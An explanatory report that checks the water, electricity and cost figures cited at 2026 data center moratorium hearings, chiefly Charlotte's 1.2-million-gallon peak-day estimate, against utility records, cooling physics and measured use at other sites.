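# Water, power and bill figures cited in the May 2026 data center moratorium hearings, compared with measured data

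## The May 2026 hearings and the figures people cited

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store files, run websites and, increasingly, train and run artificial intelligence. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment, much of which uses water. Many data centers are small enough to look like any other commercial building. Hyperscale data centers, the kind that brought crowds to public meetings in 2026, are campuses for cloud computing or AI that can each draw as much power as a small city.

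In May 2026, councils and town boards across the United States held hearings on whether to stop taking applications for new data centers for a few months or a year. By June, legislators in 14 states had proposed statewide versions, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). Residents, who were worried about water, power bills, noise and diesel exhaust, cited figures at the hearings, and so did city staff, utilities and developers. Very few of the figures on any side came from a meter at a working data center. Most were forecasts, maximums or comparisons, and listeners could seldom tell which.

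### What a moratorium does

A moratorium is a temporary legal pause on accepting or approving applications for a type of development. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that existing data centers could keep running during the city's pause and that developers with approved projects could keep building. Bruce Thompson, a lawyer quoted in WHQR's *Charlotte City Council to host public meeting on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026), called a moratorium a "time out" in which officials gather information and update their rules.

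North Carolina, where two of the hearings below took place, requires local governments to justify a moratorium. According to the City of Charlotte's slides for a June 1 committee meeting (2026), state law requires the government to describe the problem, explain why other remedies would be inadequate, name the approvals it is pausing, set an end date, and give a schedule of what it will do in the meantime. It cannot pause projects that already have building permits, complete applications or approved site plans, or whose owners have spent substantial money in good faith relying on an approval. The only exception is an imminent threat to public health or safety, which the government must show with facts.

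Chatham County, North Carolina, passed a one-year moratorium in February 2026, and a developer sued in April, arguing among other things that its data center was exempt. Thompson worried more about reputation than about lawsuits. He said the state's 18-month moratorium on wind energy in 2017 had sent developers looking at other states.

### Charlotte

Charlotte's ordinance allowed data centers "by right" in nine zoning districts, so developers there needed no special approval. In April, Mayor Vi Lyles broke a tie to keep a public hearing off the calendar, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council to finally debate data centers freeze* (2026). By then, American Real Estate Partners had started building PowerHouse Charlotte, a campus of five two-story data centers in the University City district.

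The best-known figure in the debate came from the May 11 council meeting. City staff said a data center under construction near University Place might need as much as 1.2 million gallons of water a day during the summer, roughly what 4,000 homes use, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns*. The same day, Axios' *What even is a data center?* (2026) cited the city's presentation but omitted both "as much as" and "during the summer", reporting that the PowerHouse site "uses" 1.2 million gallons a day. The developer did not expect to finish even the first building until spring 2027.

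The council voted that night to hold a hearing on May 26. Charlotte was in a drought and under water restrictions. About 50 protesters gathered outside the government center before the hearing. WHQR's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing* (2026) reported that 36 people signed up to speak. Bisnow's *Charlotte Locals Speak Out Against Data Centers* repeated a local newsletter's count that five of them did not support a pause.

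One resident told the council about plans for a 300-megawatt, 2.5-million-square-foot data center in his neighborhood, and said that a city of 750,000 people could run on the energy it would use. WSOC TV (2026) reported the remark without naming him. His description fits no single project on the city's list. The 300-megawatt project, PowerHouse, covers 1.25 million square feet. The Moores Chapel Road campus of the developer Digital Realty covers about 2.5 million square feet including its offices, but the city lists it at 400 megawatts.

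Another speaker said the Moores Chapel campus would start at 400 megawatts and grow to 750, up to 14 times the residential power demand of Mooresville, a smaller city nearby. The speaker was probably Craig Reynolds, a business executive. Bisnow quoted him as saying that data centers can command "eight to 14 times the combined residential power" of a city.

Brandon Jones, the Catawba Riverkeeper at a local conservation nonprofit, focused more on indirect water use, the water that power plants consume to supply a data center. In his testimony, published the next day in *Comments on the Charlotte Data Center Moratorium* (Drinkard, 2026), he scaled down the Catawba Nuclear Station's use of about 30 million gallons a day for 2,300 megawatts. For 400 megawatts, that comes to 5.2 million gallons a day, more than four times the city's figure for PowerHouse. Jones also said the region's water plan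 leaves out growth in data center demand because there is too little reliable information to forecast it.

Speakers also cited a data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, that had used 30 million gallons of water without paying for it. This figure refers to water that was actually used, but the developer, QTS, says it went to construction, not cooling, according to TechRadar's *One of the biggest data center projects in the US*.

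People who spoke against a pause struggled to be heard over the booing. Collin Brown, a land use attorney, said data centers were becoming critical infrastructure, "just like utilities and roads". WCCB Charlotte's *Charlotte Residents weigh in on proposed data center moratorium* quotes Bobbi Jo Lazarus, who represents real estate developers, as saying that the city could not step backward on the infrastructure behind modern business and education, though she acknowledged that residents' questions needed answers. Larry Shaheen, a commercial real estate lawyer, talked about tax revenue and told the council that it had no authority to stop a project already under construction or to change certain zoning classifications.

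Opponents also objected, according to city staff's summary of the hearing, that people were applying misinformation about hyperscale sites to data centers in general. The objection had some merit. American Tower's plan for Hood Road in east Charlotte had drawn the most anger, and nearly 6,000 people had signed a petition against it. The petition's organizers wrote that the project would use "massive amounts of electricity and water". The city lists it at 3 megawatts, a hundredth of PowerHouse's low estimate.

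On June 8 the council voted unanimously for a 150-day moratorium, to run until November 5, and later extended it into October 2027. Council member Victoria Watlington said, "When we can agree on the facts, then we can talk about good policy" (WFAE, *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium*). The moratorium was believed to be the city's first on new development in modern times (Fahey, 2026, *Data center pause highlights growth debate*).

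The vote stopped little of what people had come to complain about. Of the four projects on the city's list, the moratorium paused only American Tower's, which is 3 megawatts. The other three, which total at least 712 megawatts, are going ahead. PowerHouse, which the city lists at 300 to 500 megawatts, was exempt because the council had approved its zoning plan in 2023. Digital Realty's 400-megawatt campus was exempt under a 2025 approval, as was the company's 12-megawatt project in the city center. The moratorium could not reopen the decision to allow the large sites, so for those sites the figures cited in May bear on how the city and its utilities will accommodate them.

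### Lysander, Cumberland County and Cheyenne

Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, had already adopted a six-month moratorium on data centers. A local developer was waiting for permission to connect a proposed 300-megawatt data center on 120 acres there to the grid. The planning board took nine minutes on April 27 to recommend the moratorium, partly because publicly available information on data centers "may be inconsistent" (Town of Lysander, *Planning Board Meeting*, 2026). More than 350 residents came to the town board's hearing on May 7, where Supervisor Kevin Rode asked people to speak about the moratorium and not the merits of data centers. The board adopted the moratorium 4–0, and the published minutes mention no speaker against it (Town of Lysander, 2026).

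The merits were officially not up for discussion, so Lysander's figures circulated mostly in a petition. Willis (2026) reported in *Lysander Town Board voting tonight on temporary data center moratorium* that more than 1,800 people had signed it by the day of the vote. In the petition, *Moratorium Preventing Data Center in Lysander, NY*, Citizens Against Lysander Data Center wrote that 300 megawatts could power 200,000 homes. The group also wrote that a data center that size uses 1 million to more than 5 million gallons of water a day and that the hum of its cooling system often exceeds 80 decibels.

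In Cumberland County, North Carolina, most of the 21 people who spoke on May 18 wanted a pause, some for as long as three years. The developer Eric Little, who did not, told the commissioners that a client of his company, PRSM Group, wanted to build a 225-megawatt data center in an industrial park. He agreed that critics "have good points" and called some data centers in Utah and Texas "horrible", but said newer ones were better.

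Timothy Bryant, who runs the city-owned utility in Fayetteville, the county seat, also opposed a moratorium. He said a special rate for large customers already made them pay for the equipment and generation they needed, and that new data centers "require minimal amounts of water" because of closed-loop cooling. CityView, a local news site, reported no gallon figure from him, so his water claim is harder to check against meter readings than the petition's 5 million gallons. The commissioners took no action that night.

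The same day in Cheyenne, Wyoming, a council committee heard four hours of testimony on a one-year moratorium and sent it on without a recommendation. Councilman Mark Moody, who had proposed the moratorium, said he could verify 40 to 43 data center projects in the area but not the 70 a colleague mentioned.

Mayor Patrick Collins replied with utility records, which few others cited that month. He said the city's existing data centers used 200 acre-feet of water a year, or 1.48% of all the water the local utility sold (Jean, 2026, *Cheyenne City Committee Won't Support — Or Reject — Data Center Moratorium*). An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, so they used roughly 180,000 gallons a day. He added that city staff lacked the expertise for an environmental study and that others regulated the grid. Some residents were unpersuaded and asked how often operators flush and refill a closed-loop system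 and where the chemically treated water goes. Their question was fair because the mayor's percentage covered only Cheyenne's existing data centers, and the moratorium concerned future ones.

Workers argued against a pause on personal grounds. Crystal Edmonds-Carter said the jobs let parents stay near their children on a good wage, and asked for "smart oversight" instead. Matthew Miles, a pipefitter quoted by WyoFile, said tradesmen from across Wyoming had been working out of state until Meta's project brought them home. On May 26, while Charlotte was holding its hearing, the Cheyenne council rejected the moratorium 8–1. Some members thought the questions it was meant to study had already been answered, according to Wyoming Public Media's *No pause on data centers for Cheyenne* (2026).

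### Units and distinctions

Most of the confusion in these figures comes from a handful of distinctions.

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of using electricity, as miles per hour is a rate of covering distance. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity used by drawing one megawatt for an hour. A data center drawing 300 MW around the clock uses 7,200 MWh in a day. Power plants and wires have to be big enough to supply the megawatts, while the energy part of a customer's bill depends on the total amount of electricity used.

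The megawatt figure in a news story is nearly always the site's stated capacity, which is the largest load the developer says it will draw or asks the utility to be able to serve. Average load is lower, and the ratio of average load to peak load over a period is called the load factor. CityView compared Little's 225 MW with the Fayetteville utility's average load of 228 MW, which serves about 86,500 customers, but the first figure is a maximum and the second is an average. If the data center peaked at 225 MW and had a load factor of 70% (a number picked only for illustration), it would average about 158 MW. That is less than CityView's comparison suggests, but still more than two thirds of the average load of the utility's other customers.

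Peak-day water use is the amount a site takes on its hottest or busiest day. It can be several times the annual average because many cooling systems need far more water in hot weather. For example, a data center that uses 1 million gallons on each of 30 hot days and 200,000 on every other day averages about 266,000 gallons a day over the year. The water utility has to plan its pumps and pipes for the 1 million gallons, but multiplying that peak by 365 overstates the year's use almost fourfold.

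Water figures can measure either withdrawal, which is the water a site takes from a river or a main, or consumption, which is the part that evaporates. WFAE (2026) reported that a 300 MW project in Apex, North Carolina, which the developers cancelled in March, would have used up to 1 million gallons a day, with a third of it evaporating. The project's water use could accurately be given as up to 1 million gallons a day, which the pipes would have had to carry, or as a third of that, which the river would have lost in a drought.

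How much water a data center evaporates depends on how it is cooled. Evaporative cooling uses more water but less electricity than dry cooling. *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), a set of slides for Vermont legislators, quotes an industry statement that cooling with water cuts electricity demand by 25–35% at the summer peak. A town that requires dry cooling may therefore increase the load on the grid.

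Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid past the computers, but the site may still consume water, because the outdoor equipment that releases the heat can use either dry air or evaporation. Speakers at several hearings nonetheless treated the term "closed-loop" as settling the water question. Collins said two data centers under construction in Cheyenne would each need 2 acre-feet (about 650,000 gallons) to fill the loop and would recirculate it for up to six years. Over six years, that averages around 300 gallons a day per data center, which is very little, but it covers the site's cooling only if the outdoor equipment is dry. Slides presented at the Utah Legislature describe the adoption of low-water cooling as still limited.

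### The figures, by kind

The table sorts the main figures by type. A forecast estimates what a site will do, and a maximum is the most it might do. An analogy expresses a quantity in familiar terms, such as a number of homes. A measurement comes from a meter, a bill or a monitor.

| Figure | Who cited it, and where | Kind of number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, or about 4,000 homes | City staff, Charlotte, May 11 | Forecast of a maximum, with an analogy | WFAE |
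| 300 MW, enough for a city of 750,000 people | Unnamed resident, Charlotte, May 26 | Stated capacity turned into an analogy | WSOC TV |
| 400 MW growing to 750 MW, up to 14 times Mooresville's residential demand | Speaker, Charlotte, May 26 | Stated capacity, a forecast of growth and an analogy | WSOC TV |
| 5.2 million gallons a day of indirect water use per 400 MW | Brandon Jones, Charlotte, May 26 | Estimate, scaled from one power plant's approximate use | Drinkard |
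| 30 million gallons used without payment in Fayetteville, Georgia | Speakers, Charlotte, May 26 | Total of past use, for construction by the developer's account | WHQR |
| 300 MW, enough for 200,000 homes | Petition, Lysander | Stated capacity turned into an analogy | Citizens Against Lysander Data Center |
| 1 million to over 5 million gallons of water a day | Petition, Lysander | General range for 300 MW sites, not a forecast for this one | Citizens Against Lysander Data Center |
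| Often over 80 decibels | Petition, Lysander | Reports from other places, with no distance given | Citizens Against Lysander Data Center |
| 225 MW | Eric Little, Cumberland County, May 18 | Stated capacity | CityView |
| 200 acre-feet of water a year, 1.48% of water sold | Mayor Patrick Collins, Cheyenne, May 18 | Measurement, as an annual total | Jean |
| 2 acre-feet to fill a closed loop | Mayor Patrick Collins, Cheyenne, May 18 | Forecast for two sites under construction | Jean |

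None of these figures is a permit limit, the most that a regulator allows a source to release or use. This is a little surprising, because residents in both Charlotte and Lysander complained about diesel generators, and air permits for generators set such limits. The table also includes a figure from one town that 300 MW could supply 200,000 homes, and a figure from another that it could supply a city of 750,000 people. These don't directly contradict each other, because a home usually holds more than one person and a city also uses power outside homes.

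## What Charlotte's 1.2 million gallons a day means

On May 11, Charlotte city staff said a data center being built near University Place could use "as much as" 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, WFAE reported. That figure is a forecast of peak-day use, not an annual average.

Axios identified the site as PowerHouse Charlotte. The project list that the City of Charlotte (2026) published in June supports this, because the other three projects on it are in other parts of the city. The city lists PowerHouse at 1.25 million square feet, but JSA's *PowerHouse and Town Lane Announce Acquisition of Future Data Center in NC* describes five buildings with 2.5 million square feet and 300 megawatts of "secured critical power", which could grow to 500 megawatts. The resident who made the comparison to 750,000 people also described a 300-megawatt, 2.5-million-square-foot data center, so he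 was probably talking about PowerHouse and using the developer's numbers.

Neither WFAE nor Axios reported how staff arrived at 1.2 million gallons. The figure may have come from a water impact study, which the city already does for all large water users, according to the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026). They also didn't report whether the figure covers all five buildings, whether it includes water discharged to the sewer, or whether the buildings would use drinking water. Arithmetic can narrow down the answers to the first two questions.

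### How many homes

Staff compared 1.2 million gallons a day to the use of about 4,000 homes, which implies 300 gallons per home per day. *Rates & Fees*, from the city-run utility Charlotte Water, bases the average monthly bill on 7 Ccf. One Ccf is 100 cubic feet, or 748 gallons, so the average customer uses 5,236 gallons a month, or about 172 a day. At that rate, 1.2 million gallons would supply about 7,000 homes.

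Even 172 gallons may be too high. According to *Water Consumption*, a page of local statistics, the average single-family household used 177 gallons a day in 2010 and 152 in 2020. The same page cites an estimate by Sustain Charlotte, a local nonprofit, that households used 5,236 gallons a month in 2012. That is exactly 7 Ccf, so the utility's figure for the "average customer" may be more than a decade old.

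| Gallons per home per day | Where the figure comes from | Homes that 1.2 million gallons would supply |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Implied by city staff's comparison | 4,000 |
| 177 | Single-family average, 2010 (*Water Consumption*) | 6,800 |
| 172 | Average customer's bill (Charlotte Water) | 7,000 |
| 152 | Single-family average, 2020 (*Water Consumption*) | 7,900 |

The staff comparison therefore made the data center look smaller than the utility's own numbers would have. Staff may have had innocent reasons for this, since 300 gallons a day is a common rule of thumb for an American family. They may also have been comparing a summer day at the data center with a summer day at a house, when sprinklers are running. That would be fair, and in one respect fairer than the 7,000 figure, which compares the data center's hottest day with a home's average day. For a hot day, the right number of homes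 is probably between the staff's figure and 7,000.

### Share of the city's supply

Charlotte Water's treatment plants supply 118 million gallons on an average day and can treat up to 174 million, according to the utility's March slides (Charlotte Water, 2026). A fact sheet from the utility gives a slightly higher average of 124.55 million. PowerHouse's peak day would be about 1% of either average and 0.7% of capacity. The utility serves 1.2 million people, so the estimate comes to one extra gallon per person per day.

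A peak-day estimate should be compared with the utility's own peak day, but neither document includes that figure. The utility's peak should fall between the average and the capacity, which would put PowerHouse's share between 0.7% and 1%.

An Axios article put the total use of all Charlotte Water customers at 11 million gallons a day, which is too low by a factor of about ten. At that total, one campus would use a ninth of the city's water. The error may have come from dropping a digit or from using the average flow at a single wastewater plant, Mallard Creek, which is 10.7 million gallons a day.

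One percent is a lot for a single customer, though a utility with this much spare capacity can probably supply it on most days. Another large site, Digital Realty's 400-megawatt campus on Moores Chapel Road, is also going ahead. If it used water at the same rate per megawatt as PowerHouse, it would add 1.6 million gallons on a peak day, and the two together would use more than 2% of the city's average supply. The campus may have a different cooling system, however, in which case that rate would not apply.

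### Checking the estimate against the heat

Nearly all of a data center's electricity becomes heat that has to leave the building, so its power draw limits how much water its cooling could evaporate.

A site that draws 300 megawatts, or 300 million joules per second, gives off about 26 trillion joules of heat a day. Evaporating one kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 million joules, so removing all the heat that way would take about 10.6 million kilograms of water a day, which is 10.6 million liters or 2.8 million gallons.

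The staff estimate is 43% of that amount. If PowerHouse ran at a full 300 megawatts and all 1.2 million gallons evaporated, 43% of the heat would leave as water vapor and the rest would warm the outside air. This is plausible because many cooling systems combine the two methods, using air alone when they can and adding water when the weather is too hot for that.

From the same figures, the site would use an estimated 4.5 million liters of water and, at 300 megawatts, 7.2 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, or 0.63 liters per kilowatt-hour. Data center operators report a similar ratio, water usage effectiveness (WUE), but they divide only by the electricity that goes to the computers. The 0.63 is a WUE only if the computers alone draw 300 megawatts. They may, since "critical power" in the industry usually means power for the computing equipment. In that case the fans, pumps and chillers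 would draw additional power, the site would have more heat to shed, and evaporation would remove somewhat less than 43% of it.

The share of heat this water could remove depends heavily on the load. At 500 megawatts, the top of the city's range, removing all the heat by evaporation would take 4.7 million gallons a day. The 1.2 million gallons in the staff estimate would remove 26% of the heat, using 0.38 liters per kilowatt-hour. If the campus peaked at 70% of 300 megawatts, the same amount of water would remove 61%.

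The calculation also suggests that staff were describing the whole campus, or most of it. Split evenly, 300 megawatts comes to 60 per building. A 60-megawatt building that shed all its heat by evaporation would use about 560,000 gallons a day, less than half the estimate. The first building, which opens in spring 2027, will therefore probably use far less than 1.2 million gallons a day, and low use that year would not prove the staff estimate wrong.

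The heat balance shows that the estimate of 1.2 million gallons a day for PowerHouse is physically reasonable and that the site could use considerably more. It does not confirm that PowerHouse will use 1.2 million gallons. A 300-megawatt site with entirely dry cooling could evaporate almost no water, though it would use more electricity.

### Water that goes down the drain

The calculation so far has assumed that all the water evaporates, but in a cooling tower some of it doesn't. Evaporation leaves dissolved minerals behind, and if they build up, they form scale and corrode the equipment. Operators therefore drain some of the mineral-rich water, called blowdown, and replace it with fresh water.

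How much water operators drain depends on how concentrated they let the minerals become. If an operator drains the water once it is five times as salty as the supply, each gallon drained, called blowdown, carries out the minerals from five gallons of supply. For every five gallons the site withdraws, four evaporate and one goes down the drain. If the operator drains the water when it is only twice as salty as the supply, half of the water withdrawn goes down the drain.

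If the staff estimate is a withdrawal, which is what a utility would normally plan for, the amount that evaporates is smaller:

| Concentration when drained | Drained (gallons a day) | Evaporated (gallons a day) | Share of the heat from 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the supply | 600,000 | 600,000 | 21% |
| 3 times | 400,000 | 800,000 | 29% |
| 5 times | 240,000 | 960,000 | 34% |
| No blowdown | 0 | 1,200,000 | 43% |

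Blowdown can also push withdrawal above the 2.8 million gallons a day that a 300-megawatt site could evaporate. If that site shed all its heat by evaporation and drained water with five times the supply's concentration of dissolved minerals, it would withdraw about 3.5 million gallons a day.

The Lysander petition claimed that a 300-megawatt data center uses between 1 million and more than 5 million gallons of water a day. The lower figure is ordinary. To reach 5 million, a site would have to remove all its heat by evaporation and also drain about 2.2 million gallons a day, almost as much as it evaporated. That is possible but wasteful, and an operator paying for the water would have good reason to avoid it.

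The cancelled project in Apex was closer to the wasteful end. WFAE reported that it would have evaporated only a third of its water, so it would have drained the other two-thirds. With the same split, PowerHouse would evaporate 400,000 gallons on a peak day and return 800,000 to the sewer.

### Drinking water or reclaimed water

Reclaimed water is treated wastewater supplied for uses other than drinking. Charlotte Water produces it at the Mallard Creek plant, which filters the water and disinfects it with ultraviolet light. The plant serves 47 square miles northeast of Uptown, including the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, according to the Institute for Sustainable Infrastructure's *A Stronger Water Future for a Growing Charlotte* (2026). PowerHouse is in the same part of the city.

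In its March slides, Charlotte Water listed "Data Center" under "Potential New Users" of the Mallard Creek system, beside plans for an expansion of 8 million gallons a day. The slides do not name the data center, but PowerHouse is the obvious candidate because of its location. At an August 19 meeting of the city's data center task force, the utility's representatives also discussed cooling some data centers with reclaimed water, according to Govly's summary, *Data Centers Task Force Meeting* (2026). But the slides list the data center as a potential user, not a customer, and neither they nor the summary connects reclaimed water to the 1.2 million gallons, so the estimate may not refer to reclaimed water.

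The Mallard Creek system could in theory supply that much. Its permit allows 4 million gallons of reclaimed water a day, and the plant treats an average of 10.7 million gallons of wastewater. Existing use is small. The Tradition Golf Course took 14.5 million gallons in 2025, and the university has a 30-year agreement for 53 million gallons a year. The university agreement required 15,000 feet of new pipe and a $5 million investment by the utility. Together, those amounts average about 185,000 gallons a day. PowerHouse would take more than six times that on a peak day.

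UNC Charlotte says it planned to use the water in chillers as well as on playing fields, which makes it a useful precedent. *Water Reuse Opportunities and Considerations for Data Center Cooling* (2026), by Melanie Holmer of the engineering firm Jacobs, also identifies large data centers as candidates for reclaimed cooling water.

Each gallon of reclaimed water the site uses replaces a gallon of drinking water. Cartagena Vaca and Wei (2026), in *Reclaiming Cooling*, calculated that the extra electricity and chemicals for treatment consume 0.93 liters of water per cubic meter supplied, or less than 0.1%. For PowerHouse on a peak day, that would be about 1,100 gallons. Manner (2026), in *Data Center Task Force Meeting*, a presentation for an Illinois sanitary district, estimated more cautiously that reuse in cooling towers would cut new water use by 80%. At that rate, PowerHouse would still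 need 240,000 gallons of fresh water on its hottest day.

Charlotte takes its drinking water from the Catawba, but Mallard Creek flows the other way, toward the Rocky River, so drinking water used in University City leaves the Catawba basin for good, whether it evaporates or goes down the drain. Charlotte Water calls this an interbasin transfer, and the state regulates any transfer that exceeds 2 million gallons a day. The city's certificate allows it to move 33 million gallons a day from the Catawba to the Rocky River basin.

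If PowerHouse used drinking water, the Catawba would lose the full 1.2 million gallons on a peak day, whether the data center consumed the water or only withdrew it. If PowerHouse used reclaimed water, it would take no additional water from the Catawba. Mallard Creek and the Rocky River would lose water instead, because they would otherwise receive the treated wastewater. Evaporating 960,000 gallons, for example, would remove about 9% of the treatment plant's average flow. People downstream might reasonably care about that loss in a dry summer.

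Another advantage of reclaimed water is that its supply holds up fairly well in a drought. Restrictions mostly cut outdoor uses such as sprinklers, whose water never reaches the sewer, while people keep sending water there by showering and flushing toilets.

However, the Mallard Creek system has had a long shutdown. In 2014 an operator noticed an oily substance in the wastewater. Someone had illegally dumped polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and Charlotte Water shut off the reclaimed supply until summer 2024. A data center that relied on this system would need either a backup supply or a way to cool without water. If the backup were the drinking water main, the utility would have to be ready to supply up to 1.2 million gallons a day, even if the site rarely used it.

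### The peak day and the year

Multiplying 1.2 million gallons by 365 gives 438 million gallons a year. PowerHouse would use that much only if every day were as hot as the hottest day in July. Cool outside air can remove more of the heat by itself, so a system that combines dry and evaporative cooling needs little or no water in cool weather.

The staff estimate does not include average daily use, so the annual total is a guess. If the average day were half the peak, the year's use would be 219 million gallons. If it were a quarter, the total would be about 110 million. Actual use can be even lower. Meta's 30-megawatt data center in Forest City, North Carolina, used 4.2 million gallons in 2024, according to WFAE. Ten sites like it would use 42 million gallons a year, about a tenth of the 438 million gallons that result from multiplying the daily peak by 365.

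Data centers' annual water use is often relatively modest but concentrated on the hottest days, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems. Peak demand at a large site with evaporative cooling can often exceed 1 million gallons a day, and some planned sites may reach 8 million, so PowerHouse's estimate is not unusual.

The utility still has to size its pipes for the peak. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 1.2 million gallons is about 830 gallons a minute, and the afternoon rate could be higher. A main built for half that would be enough for much of the year but would fall short in a heat wave, when the data center and other customers' sprinklers draw water at the same time. The extra capacity goes unused in winter. The City of Charlotte says it already makes developers pay for the upgrades their projects require.

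During a drought, total use over the dry spell is what matters, because a reservoir falls over weeks and months. Sixty days at the peak rate would come to 72 million gallons, which is somewhat too high because not every summer day is the hottest. For a summer drought, the annual average would understate use by more than the peak rate overstates it, because the average includes the months when the site needs the least water.

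Charlotte's drought restrictions on water use were still in force in early June 2026, according to *Charlotte water restrictions continue during statewide drought* (Montes Lara, 2026). *What are Charlotte Water's top customers doing to cut back on water usage?* (Bruno, 2026) reports that in July, residents could water their lawns only two days a week, could not wash their cars at home, and faced limits on filling pools. The utility had lifted the mandatory restrictions by November 3, according to *Charlotte Water lifts mandatory restrictions as drought conditions improve* (Lee, 2026).

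PowerHouse had no servers to cool that summer. In a future drought, its demand could offset part of what residents saved. If restrictions cut the city's average use by 5% (an illustrative figure), they would save about 6 million gallons a day, and PowerHouse's peak demand would offset a fifth of that. Using reclaimed water would largely avoid this.

Brandon Jones, the Catawba Riverkeeper, raised the same problem at the May 26 hearing. He wanted large data centers to have conservation plans that comply with the Low Inflow Protocol, which utilities and others that draw from the Catawba follow to make the supply last during a drought. In comments published by Drinkard, he called it "hypocritical" to restrict residents' water while permitting facilities that cannot or will not cut back.

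The City of Charlotte told council members in August that it could require a conservation plan as part of an application, but not a particular cooling system, because the building code governs that. PowerHouse already has its zoning approval, so a new application requirement might not apply to it.

Price is unlikely to limit PowerHouse's water use either. Charlotte Water discourages heavy household use by charging $2.11 for each of the first 4 Ccf a month and $11.93 for each one above 16. Commercial customers pay $3.65 per Ccf for non-irrigation water, however much they use. At that rate, 1.2 million gallons of drinking water would cost PowerHouse about $5,900 a day before sewer charges and fixed fees.

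## Measured water use at data centers

PowerHouse had no servers running in 2026, so nobody can check Charlotte's figure of 1.2 million gallons a day against the site's own meter. Meter readings from working data centers can show whether the figure is high or low for a site that size. Good readings are scarce because most operators publish only one annual total for all their sites, while a utility sizing a pipe needs to know how much water a single site uses on a hot day.

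### What the meters recorded

The Dalles, Oregon, a town of about 16,200 people, has an unusually long record of data center water use. Google's data centers there used 104 million gallons in 2012 and 434 million in 2024, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB, 2026). OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026) reports a 2025 total of nearly 550 million gallons, almost 40% of the city's water use. That averages 1.5 million gallons a day, more than Charlotte staff expect PowerHouse to use on its hottest day. But Google had three sites in the town in 2024 and has since finished another building, according to OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026), so each site averages perhaps half a million gallons a day.

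Most of this water evaporates. Google used 355 million gallons in The Dalles in 2021, according to city records cited in WaterWatch's *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. Google's *Data Center Water Profile* (2023) puts its 2021 consumption at almost 275 million gallons, or 77% of what the city supplied. Homes consume only 5–15% of the water they take and return the rest to the sewer, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*.

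Data centers can therefore account for a much larger share of a region's water consumption than of its withdrawals. Around Washington, D.C., they account for 1% of withdrawals but 9% of annual consumption, and up to 12% of consumption in summer, according to *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026), a fact sheet by ICPRB, the interstate commission that coordinates the region's water supply. The commission started from utility records for Loudoun and Prince William counties in Virginia and estimated use elsewhere from power capacity. It found that the area's data centers consumed about 4 million gallons on an average day in 2025 and 15 million on the peak day.

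Data centers in Loudoun County used 10.9 million gallons of water on the peak day of 2024. Their computing load was about 4,013 megawatts, so they used 2,716 gallons per megawatt. PowerHouse's figure of 1.2 million gallons for 300 megawatts is 4,000 gallons per megawatt, about 50% more. Many of Loudoun's data centers use dry cooling, so a site that evaporates water in hot weather should use more per megawatt. ICPRB found that sites with evaporative cooling can use as much as 8,500 gallons per megawatt on a peak day, about twice PowerHouse's rate.

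Data centers in Hillsboro, Oregon, are at the low end of measured water use. About 14 sites there, most of them with closed-loop cooling, used 111 million gallons in 2025, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026). That averages about 22,000 gallons a day per site. The total is uncertain because the utility has no billing category for data centers and matched meters to a list of addresses. Another version of the city's statement put the 2025 total at 88.5 million gallons. Meta's data center in Forest City, North Carolina, used less per day, averaging about 11,500 gallons in 2024.

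Water use varies as widely among companies as among sites. Amazon's data centers worldwide used 2.5 billion gallons in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*. That is 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour, against 1.15 for Google. The gap is nearly tenfold, too large to be explained by some companies counting withdrawals and others consumption. If Google's figure is a withdrawal, applying the ratio of consumption to withdrawal at The Dalles lowers it only to about 0.9. Amazon says it cools with air 90% of the time. Amazon and Meta also have the lowest water use per kilowatt-hour in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an Amazon-funded comparison of the twenty largest operators. Seven of the twenty don't publish this figure.

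The table converts annual totals to daily averages. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Site | Year | Size | Cooling | Average day (gallons) | Peak day (gallons) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHouse, Charlotte | Forecast | 300 MW | — | — | 1.2 million | WFAE |
| Google, The Dalles, Oregon (several sites) | 2025 | — | Cooling towers | 1.5 million | About 3.3 million, estimated below | OregonLive; *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* |
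| All data centers, Loudoun County, Virginia | 2024 | About 4,013 MW | Largely dry | — | 10.9 million | *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* |
| All data centers, Washington area (consumption only) | 2025 | — | About 40% air only | 4 million | 15 million | ICPRB |
| About 14 sites, Hillsboro, Oregon | 2025 | — | Mostly closed-loop | 304,000 in total | — | City of Hillsboro |
| Meta, Forest City, North Carolina | 2024 | 30 MW | — | 11,500 | — | WFAE |

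### The hottest day

A customer's peaking factor is its water use on its highest-use day divided by its average daily use. For most groups of customers, the factor is between 1.5 and 2.5. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* gives a range of 3 to 10 for data centers, with the lowest factors at sites that run cooling towers all year. In The Dalles, the part of the water system where Google is the main customer has a measured factor of 2.21. If Google's own use has the same factor, it used about 3.3 million gallons on its highest-use day in 2025.

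Sites that use less water over the year tend to have higher peaks relative to their average use. Microsoft's data center in West Des Moines, Iowa, cools with outside air and adds evaporative cooling in hot weather. According to utility records for 2022 to 2025, it used 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in an average month, which suggests that its peak day was at least 6.45 times its average day. It was still the utility's largest customer by annual volume in 2024 and 2025. In 2022 the utility announced that it would consider new data centers only if they could "significantly reduce peak water usage from the current levels". In Prince William County, the combined peak water use of data centers was 10 times their average in 2024.

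These ratios give a better guess at PowerHouse's annual use than halving or quartering the peak. With a peaking factor of 2.2, a site that peaks at 1.2 million gallons a day averages about 545,000 gallons a day, or 199 million a year. With a factor of 10, it averages 120,000 a day, or 44 million a year.

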